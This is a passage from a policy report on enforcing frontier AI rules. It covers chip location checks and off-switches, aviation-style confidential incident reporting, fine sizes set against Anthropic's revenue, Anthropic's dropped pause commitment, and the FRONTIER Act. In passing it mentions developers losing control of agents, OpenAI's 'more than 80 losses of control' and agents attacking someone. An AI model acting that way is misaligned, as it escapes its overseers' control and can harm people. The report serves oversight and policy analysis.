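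| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of operations | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Off-switches and licences built into chips |
| Speculative | | Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Limits built into chips on how they connect |

Most of the usable measures depend on a cooperative company or a government with power over it. A cloud provider's billing records help an American regulator because the regulator can punish the provider for falsifying them. Rival states lack that power over each other's companies, so a treaty would need evidence from the chips themselves, which the suspected party would hold. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another but were not designed to withstand an owner who opens up the chip.

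Ansari argues that treaty hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals used by nuclear inspectors. A government with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be implausibly expensive. A back door inserted during manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect a whole production run.

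Even this standard is years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip operation counters, and four more years before enough data centres have them. A programme begun now would finish between 2032 and the end of 2034.

### Location checks in Congress

Location checks are closer to being ready for use than licences. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

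The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that does not require manufacturers to add location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department would have a year to require some "chip security mechanism", and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and that a smuggler with notice of a visit can prepare for it.

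The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not confirm this.

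On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It named no penalty for customers that refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out, though it could presumably stop selling to them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that three days later the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but at the start of December 2026 it had not voted on this one, so location checks were not yet law.

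### Abuse, other suppliers and chips already sold

The most powerful enforcement tools also provoke the most opposition. A country that buys chips with an American off-switch gives the US government leverage over its hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering cannot solve. A government could also use the switch against critics at home, and large companies could lobby it to deny licences to smaller rivals. Sharing the key among governments reduces the risk that any one of them abuses it, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would share it or what would happen if one stopped responding.

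A developer can also rent computing power from a provider in a country with looser rules, and Chinese companies can buy Chinese chips. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's chip industry, while lax ones let smuggling continue. One assessment that Ansari cites puts China's independence in chipmaking years or decades away, but another finds some Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. If the second is right, rivals could be selling chips without off-switches before the research on off-switches is finished.

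Future designs cannot add security circuits to chips that are already owned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the total.

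The law can cover some of these chips even if hardware monitoring cannot. Under the November rule, an operator abroad may need permission for chips it installed earlier if it begins renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But BIS first has to know the chips are there. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A cluster just over the rule's limit is less than a tenth of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical before tracking new ones does, because better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a violator needs.

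## Could developers' reports be believed without heavy penalties?

A company that expects a fine for every incident has a reason to find and report fewer. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, a paper on how organisations learn from mishaps, describes a consensus that fear of retribution makes people less willing to report. American aviation has acted on that belief since 1976.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

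On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

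The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and asking NASA to run it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything unsafe, including their own violations, to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details from each report and sends back the part with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. The FAA has promised not to ask for reporters' identities and may not use the reports as evidence against them.

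The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that it can then record the violation, but will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
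- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have done.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA has collected over 2.3 million reports and used them to issue more than 8,150 safety alerts.

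These figures show that people trust the system, but not how much of that trust comes from the leniency. Pilots have a stronger interest in honesty than most companies do, since they are on board when a hidden hazard causes a crash. The leniency matters to them only because the FAA can otherwise suspend their licences. Regulators also learn little about compliance from the reports, because reporting is voluntary and NASA removes the names.

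Denmark combined leniency with a duty to report. A law that took effect in August 2001 made it illegal for aviation staff not to report safety problems and for the authorities to disclose those reports. It also barred prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. Flight reports rose by more than 75%, according to a Danish paper, ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. But reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only from 15 to 40–50, so most of the increase came from other kinds of event. Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the confidentiality together, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

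### The day-care fine

A small fine can also make the behaviour it punishes more common. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

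| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the parents' contract mentioned no consequence for lateness. Parents may have feared that a centre would eventually exclude a child whose parents were late too often. The fine gave them reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed it after the fine ended. A more popular explanation is that paying made parents feel less guilty, because they were buying a service instead of imposing on a teacher.

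Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres and got the same result, with lateness rising most among families that were already often late. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described a similar situation to people in an online survey and found that fines instead reduced the lateness people expected of themselves. What parents did is better evidence than what people predict they would do, but both field studies used the same tiny fine. Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large fine would have kept parents punctual.

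The explanation about information could apply to AI developers. Before SB 53, a company that hid an incident could only guess how California would react. Now it knows that the fine under that law is at most $1 million. If companies come to believe this is the largest penalty they face, a weak law could make them less careful than no law would. California's lawsuit against OpenAI should discourage that belief, because the state asked for much more under older laws.

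### Why a company might promise less

Because SB 53 punishes broken promises, a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Suppose Northlight promises ten tests before each release and has a 5% chance of missing each one. It then has a 40% chance of breaking at least one promise. If it promises only two tests, the chance falls to about 10%, though its models are no safer.

The fine alone gives Northlight little reason to shorten its list of tests. Even if every missed test led to the maximum fine of $1 million, the shorter list would save the company only $400,000 per release on average, which is trivial against its $10 billion in revenue. A lawsuit would do more harm than the fine by taking up managers' time, drawing bad publicity and exposing embarrassing documents. OpenAI's dispute over its frameworks suggests that vague wording offers similar protection to a shorter list.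 Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by putting a minimum list of tests in the law, so that a company could not escape them by editing its framework.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the change looks like an example of this incentive. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic had described the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of ability and promised to pause if they were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment and turned some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding.

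Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened its case that others should act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On this last point, Anthropic cited RAND, which says that protecting a model against theft by the most capable states is not currently possible.

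Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring a model to be over the next threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects its risk reports to be more honest without such consequences. Although Karnofsky was defending his own work, his account of the pressure is unflattering to his employer.

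Neither explanation mentions legal liability, and the pressure Karnofsky describes came from a penalty Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic had already written a separate framework for SB 53, so the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year, since before California passed the law. Liability could have played an undisclosed part, but there is no public evidence that it did.

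Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* saw a broken promise. They wrote that people had chosen careers because of the pause commitment, and that a commitment the company can change at any time is not a real commitment. One said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, but he conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

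Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Even before the change, they thought the company was unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep, but worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

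Only reputation enforced Anthropic's pause commitment, and the company withdrew the commitment anyway. Concern for its reputation may have influenced how it did so, since it announced the change openly and explained it at length.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, but they risk their jobs and, at AI companies, often valuable shares. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company.

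SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act. The main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, but the state's labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

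In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure website, Mondaq reports. Because the RAISE Act is not yet in force, James also cited the state's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and her office's general powers. Tips could therefore lead to a case even where no AI law applies. They could also help the attorney general decide which documents to demand.

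Whistleblowing relies on penalties in two ways. An employer must fear punishment for retaliating. Employees also need to believe that somebody will act on what they report, or they have little reason to take the large personal risk of reporting it.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend "safe harbours", which would protect outside researchers from legal action for testing models in good faith. This would make reports easier to check, because researchers who fear a lawsuit from the developer may not look for problems at all.

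### Auditors with something to lose

The Gujarat experiment showed that auditors report more honestly when lying does not bring them business. An auditor may also be honest to protect its reputation with other clients, who can punish misconduct severely. Clients deserted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in early 2002, after it admitted that staff had shredded documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people.

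The threat of losing everything did not make Andersen careful. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen still approved Enron's accounts. Partners in its Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. An AI auditor would be in the Houston partners' position because there are so few frontier developers. If it had four clients of equal size, offending one would cost it a quarter of its income.

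Legal liability can outweigh that pressure if the people harmed by a false audit can sue the auditor. American courts have long been reluctant to let everyone who relied on carelessly audited accounts sue, because the claims could be limitless. The problem would be worse for safety audits, which are meant to protect the whole public. Lawmakers could instead let a regulator fine auditors and withdraw their licences, but the audit would then again depend on a penalty.

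### Investors

Once a developer sells shares to the public, a false statement about safety can also defraud investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a materially false statement in the documents it files for a share offering, even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and the banks that manage the sale can escape liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives people outside the safety team a personal reason to ask questions. A safety auditor would be liable under the same act only if the company included the auditor's findings in those documents with the auditor's consent.

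Another rule, 10b-5, prohibits fraud in any purchase or sale of shares, including private sales, but a plaintiff has to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Its former chief executive paid $1 million. Neither admitted nor denied the findings.

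Shareholders' claims can far exceed the fines in AI law. If investors value Northlight at $200 billion and its shares fall by 5% when a hidden incident comes out, shareholders lose $10 billion. Only those who bought shares while the false statement was inflating the price could claim damages, and most would settle for much less than they lost. But even 1% of the $10 billion loss would be $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation.

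But securities law protects investors, not the public. A danger that would harm only outsiders may not affect the share price, so a false statement about it may not count as material. Companies can also often stay silent. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence breaches the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes something else the company has said misleading. A developer that publishes a detailed safety report therefore takes on more legal risk than one that publishes little, which gives developers another reason to promise less.

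### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer and use the court's powers to obtain internal documents. This can expose a false report years later, but only after somebody has been harmed and can show who caused it. The risk of being sued also gives engineers a reason not to write down their doubts. American law partly avoids this problem in aviation by barring plaintiffs seeking damages from using official accident investigators' conclusions about the cause as evidence. Investigators can therefore be frank without their conclusions determining who pays damages, and victims can still sue using other evidence.

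Insurers can punish a false report by refusing to pay. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber insurance policy because the manufacturer had wrongly said that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer of AI developers could ask about their tests in the same way. This works only if the developer needs insurance, which a very rich company may not, and if the insurer can tell a good answer from a bad one. Insurers also have no history of claims from AI catastrophes to base prices on.

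Customers can demand an audit before they buy, or write a developer's safety claims into a contract and sue if the claims are false. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment to the US government can owe three times the government's loss. But customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank will ask whether a model leaks the bank's data, but it has less reason to ask whether the model helps strangers make weapons, and it may prefer a more capable model to a safer one.

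These pressures can all work without an AI regulator, but most of them depend on courts. A customer can buy from a competitor without going to court, and needs only information reliable enough to show which developer is safer.

### Proof instead of trust

Technical proof could reduce the need for penalties, because regulators do not have to trust a developer that can prove its statements. If tamper-resistant counters on Northlight's chips recorded every operation, a regulator could compare the total with Northlight's report. Northlight would have to defeat the counters to lie about the total undetected, so a fine for lying about it would matter less.

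The counters would not record what happened on chips that lacked them. Northlight could prove that it used 8 × 10^25 operations in one data centre and say nothing about another. To rule this out, a regulator needs a complete list of Northlight's chips, and getting one requires either an inspection or a penalty for leaving chips out. Northlight could also refuse to supply the proof. A customer or foreign government might then refuse to deal with it, but a regulator with no power over Northlight could do nothing.

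Technical proof also cannot show whether the company chose the right tests or looked hard enough for signs of danger, and Karnofsky felt pressure to get these judgements wrong.

### Lenient on reports, harsh on concealment

Lawmakers can protect candid reporting and still deter lying by punishing concealment much more harshly than honest mistakes, as aviation law does. A pilot who reports an honest mistake keeps their licence. An airline employee who intentionally falsifies or conceals a material fact in a required safety record can go to prison for up to five years under *49 U.S.C. § 46310* (FindLaw). According to GAIN Working Group E, New Zealand generally does not prosecute people based on the incident reports it requires, but it makes an exception for false information.

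The FAA also has a programme for companies, and its *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) contains the current rules. Under an earlier version, the FAA sent a company a letter of correction instead of a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the company reported it immediately after finding it, before the FAA had learned of it elsewhere. The company also had to agree on a thorough fix, and the FAA could reopen the case if the company did not complete it.

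An AI incident rule could follow the same pattern.

| What the company did | Aviation | A possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an honest mistake promptly | No fine or suspension, on conditions | No fine for the incident if the company reports in time and fixes the cause |
| Did not report an honest mistake that the regulator then discovered | Ordinary enforcement | Ordinary fine |
| Broke a rule deliberately | No leniency | Full fine, even if the company reports it |
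| Falsified or hid a material fact | Prison possible | Much larger fine, and personal liability for those who knew |

Leniency alone would not be enough, because a fine is only part of what an honest report costs. Suppose that preparing a report costs Northlight $1 million in staff time, that news of the incident would cost it $20 million in lost business, and that an unreported incident has a 10% chance of coming out. If reports are public, an honest one costs $21 million even with no fine, while hiding the incident costs $2 million on average before any penalty. Northlight will hide it unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $190 million. If reports are confidential and a reported incident also has a 10% chance of leaking, an honest report costs only $3 million on average, and a penalty just above $10 million is enough.

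California's SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records, but its maximum fine is a tenth of that. The law also doesn't guarantee leniency to a company that reports, and the state's emergency office can share reports with the attorney general. A rule modelled on aviation incident reporting would send reports to a body that cannot punish anyone and restrict how the attorney general could use them.

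Confidentiality would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. A pilot is hard to identify when the name is removed from one of 10,000 monthly reports, but anyone in the industry could probably guess which of a handful of developers had lost control of a large group of agents. Confidential reports also don't help customers or investors compare companies. A regulator could publish summaries, as Denmark does twice a year, and still require companies to tell anyone they have harmed.

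The leniency would need limits, or a developer could report accident after accident without consequences. The FAA's five-year condition would be too strict for a company that runs thousands of tests. OpenAI, with more than 80 losses of control, could have used up its protection almost at once. It might be better to require that the company fix the cause, so that a second incident of the same kind would not qualify for leniency.

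Aviation's reporting deadline can start when the pilot should have learned of the violation, even if they did not. The same deadline in an AI rule would also give companies a reason to monitor their models, because a company that failed to notice its own agents attacking someone could miss the deadline and lose its protection.

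## How large, fast and certain would penalties on a frontier developer have to be?

A rule that treats honest reports leniently still needs a penalty for dishonest ones, and how large that penalty must be depends on what a developer can gain by cheating. Anthropic published its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public, which makes a rough estimate possible. On those figures, a $1 million fine would not deter the company from skipping a safety test that would delay a release by a few weeks, even if punishment were certain. A fine of 3% of turnover might, but that depends heavily on which year's turnover is used.

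### What a few weeks are worth

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about $184 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

Suppose that a proper safety test would hold back a new model for four weeks. Anthropic would not lose four weeks' revenue, because customers would go on using its older models. Assume that it loses 10% of its revenue during the delay, and that half of the lost revenue would have gone on the cost of serving customers. The gain from skipping the test is then

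4 weeks × $1.29 billion × 10% × 50% = $258 million.

Only the weekly revenue comes from the accounts. The other three numbers are guesses, and the gain is proportional to each of them. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company made an operating loss in the quarter, but it can still profit from an extra sale that brings in more than it costs to serve.

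By Becker's condition, the chance of punishment has to exceed the gain divided by the fine to deter a breach. The table gives that minimum chance for three sets of guesses. "None" means the fine is smaller than the gain, so even certain punishment would not deter the breach.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Revenue lost during the delay | 5% | 10% | 20% |
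| Share of lost revenue that would have been profit | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| **Gain from skipping the test** | **$39 million** | **$258 million** | **$929 million** |
| Chance needed with a single $1 million fine | None | None | None |
| With $1 million a day for a year ($365 million) | 11% | 71% | None |
| With 3% of 2025 turnover ($138 million) | 28% | None | None |
| With 3% of 2026 turnover (about $1.5 billion) | 3% | 17% | 62% |

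The last two rows differ so much because Anthropic grew so fast. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about $50 billion. The EU caps fines at 3% of the previous financial year's revenue, so the maximum fine in December 2026 would be about an eleventh of the maximum a month later.

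The total owed under a daily fine depends on when the law treats the breach as over. If the breach ends when the company runs the missing test, the company can release the model, run the test a month later and owe at most $30 million, less than the gain even in the low case. In the middle case, even if punishment were certain, the fine would have to run for 258 days to cancel the gain.

The high case is plausible. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a four-week delay had set all of that growth back four weeks, the company would have lost about $1.7 billion in sales that quarter, slightly more than the high case assumes. Investors may care even more about the company falling behind than about lost sales. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, values the company at about $1.5 trillion at its share sale. A delay that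 reduced that value by 1% would cost investors $15 billion, ten times the largest fine in the table.

Other costs of being caught reduce the chance of punishment needed to deter a violation. If a court also confiscated the gain, the chance needed under the daily fine in the middle case would fall from 71% to 41%. Lawsuits and lost customers would lower it further. But the actual chance of punishment may be low. If each of the four steps from detection to collection had a 50% chance of success, the overall chance would be one in sixteen, and the fine in the middle case would have to exceed $4.1 billion, or about 8% of 2026 turnover.

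### A fine that arrives years later

The European Commission took two years to fine X, and the US government took three and a half to penalise Applied Materials. Such delays matter little to a company that discounts future costs at an ordinary rate. At 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine due in two years is equivalent to one of $1.2 billion today, and the chance of a fine needed to deter the company in the middle case rises from 17% to 21%. If managers discount the future by 50% a year, because they expect to have left or think the race will be over by then, the chance needed rises to 39%. A fine based on turnover can also grow during the case if the company's turnover grows.

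The delay matters more for safety. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a developer replaces its leading model every six months, a two-year case about an untested model ends four generations later. By then the model may have helped build its successors, and a flaw that the skipped test would have caught could already have affected them. Claude, for example, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026.

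### Orders that act at once

An order that blocks a release takes away the developer's gain, so the regulator does not need a fine large enough to outweigh it. Customers lose little, because they never had the model. In the middle case, each week the release is blocked costs the developer about $65 million in profit.

A regulator can halt a training run before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic's figures imply that it spent about $19 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or $69 million a day. If a halted run left a quarter of that capacity idle, the company would waste about $17 million a day, though it could reduce the loss by moving some of the chips to other work. The regulator also has to know about the run, which brings back the problem of monitoring compute.

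Withdrawing a model already on sale hurts customers as well as the developer. The United States came close to doing this on 12 June 2026, when the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this in practice forced the company to end public access altogether. The order took effect faster than a fine under any AI law could have. Bullock doesn't take a side on whether it was wise, but objects that it relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process.

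Orders need penalties too, because a developer might ignore them. Suppose a suspended model earns 30% of Anthropic's revenue, and half of this is profit. Keeping it on sale would bring in about $28 million a day, so a daily fine would have to exceed that, or someone would have to face prison.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It set fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation, and let federal and state attorneys general ask courts for injunctions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large frontier developers would have had to hire a government-licensed private verifier every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office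 in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would have run the scheme.

Bullock called the draft the best federal plan yet but found a weakness in its enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records from it, but the developer might not have to act on the verifier's findings.

The sponsors never introduced that draft. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill with four colleagues, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the daily $1 million fine and has duties that grow with the size of the company:

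- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control counts even if nobody gets hurt, unlike under California's SB 53.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and have a yearly audit.
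- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier.

The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This goes further than checking whether the company kept its own promises, so a developer could not pass the review by promising less. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and the government at the same time. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations. The bill still lists no fine for rejecting them, so it only partly closes the gap that Bullock found.

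In the most urgent cases, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training, release or internal use. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages of suspension. A provisional order takes effect at once and expires after 45 days. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a fresh finding.

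A developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court, but the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Defying an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is well below the $28 million a day Anthropic might earn by carrying on, so the bill relies on the threat of a court injunction and of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

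The emergency power covers only models above 10^26 operations. By McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold, and the bill lets officials raise it but not lower it. But an order against one model extends to later models trained largely on its outputs, which stops a developer from copying a suspended model into a smaller one.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. President Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control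 both chambers, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be keener on a bill than the White House.

### A government examiner and a speed limit

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, considers outside audits insufficient on their own and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, according to Amuse on X's opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The piece gives no details of a fine or an appeal under his plan. An older Senate bill shows what such a review might look like. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit models above 10^26 operations to the Energy Department before release and would fine violators for each day of violation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress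 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader set of measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of development. According to Hot Air, an agency could block both the release and the internal use of a model, subject to a defined administrative process. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to build the next one.

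If that wait delayed the next model by its full length, breaking the rule would be worth $550 million to $830 million in the middle case. A fine of 3% of 2026 turnover would deter this only if the chance of punishment exceeded 37% to 55%, depending on the gain. Outsiders cannot see which model a company's researchers use, so detection would depend mostly on evaluators inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given such evaluators the full access they were promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

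Amodei's outline stresses blocking, but Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations. Such fines would keep pace with the gains in the table better than a fixed daily amount.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Gottheimer's review | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Unspecified | Blocked training or release; fines tied to revenue in Anthropic's June proposal |
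| Who decides | CAISI and licensed verifiers; attorneys general sue | New under secretary and licensed verifiers; attorneys general sue; Commerce Secretary issues orders | A government agency | A qualified agency, possibly CAISI |
| Appeal | Courts | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Unspecified | An administrative process, not yet designed |
| Status in early December 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | No recorded action since July | A proposal | An essay |

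### Big companies and scarce auditors

Critics suspect that the largest developers want these rules because smaller rivals could not afford them. Freedom Bunker paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, as saying that such laws let the incumbents "close the club behind them." Amuse on X says OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act, which adds to the suspicion.

The bill's size limits address much of this, since only companies with billions in revenue need a licensed verifier. Its fines are harder to defend because they don't scale with revenue. A developer that barely qualifies as large could have $50 million of revenue over three years, and 50 days of fines would take all of it. The same fines would equal less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue. Fines set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to small companies and a stronger threat to big ones.

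Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage of verifiers would at first weaken oversight more than it slowed companies, although Amuse on X fears it would hold them up for months. Developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If nobody qualifies, they carry on without one.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for private verification, expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods. Competition could also make them lenient, because the company still chooses its verifier, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Bullock predicts such a race to the bottom under Illinois's audit law and thinks federal licensing could prevent it. The FRONTIER Act helps guard against this by letting the government order a second assessment to check the first, and by revoking a verifier's licence if a model it approved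 turns out to be inadequately protected. But the bill largely shields verifiers from lawsuits.

Hot Air doubts that any auditor would be independent, because the people with the right skills share funders and friends with Anthropic. The bill would require verifiers to report their funding and prove their independence from the industry. If officials apply this requirement strictly, they will have even fewer candidates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government examiners might be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier developers to assess.

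### Who holds the off-switch

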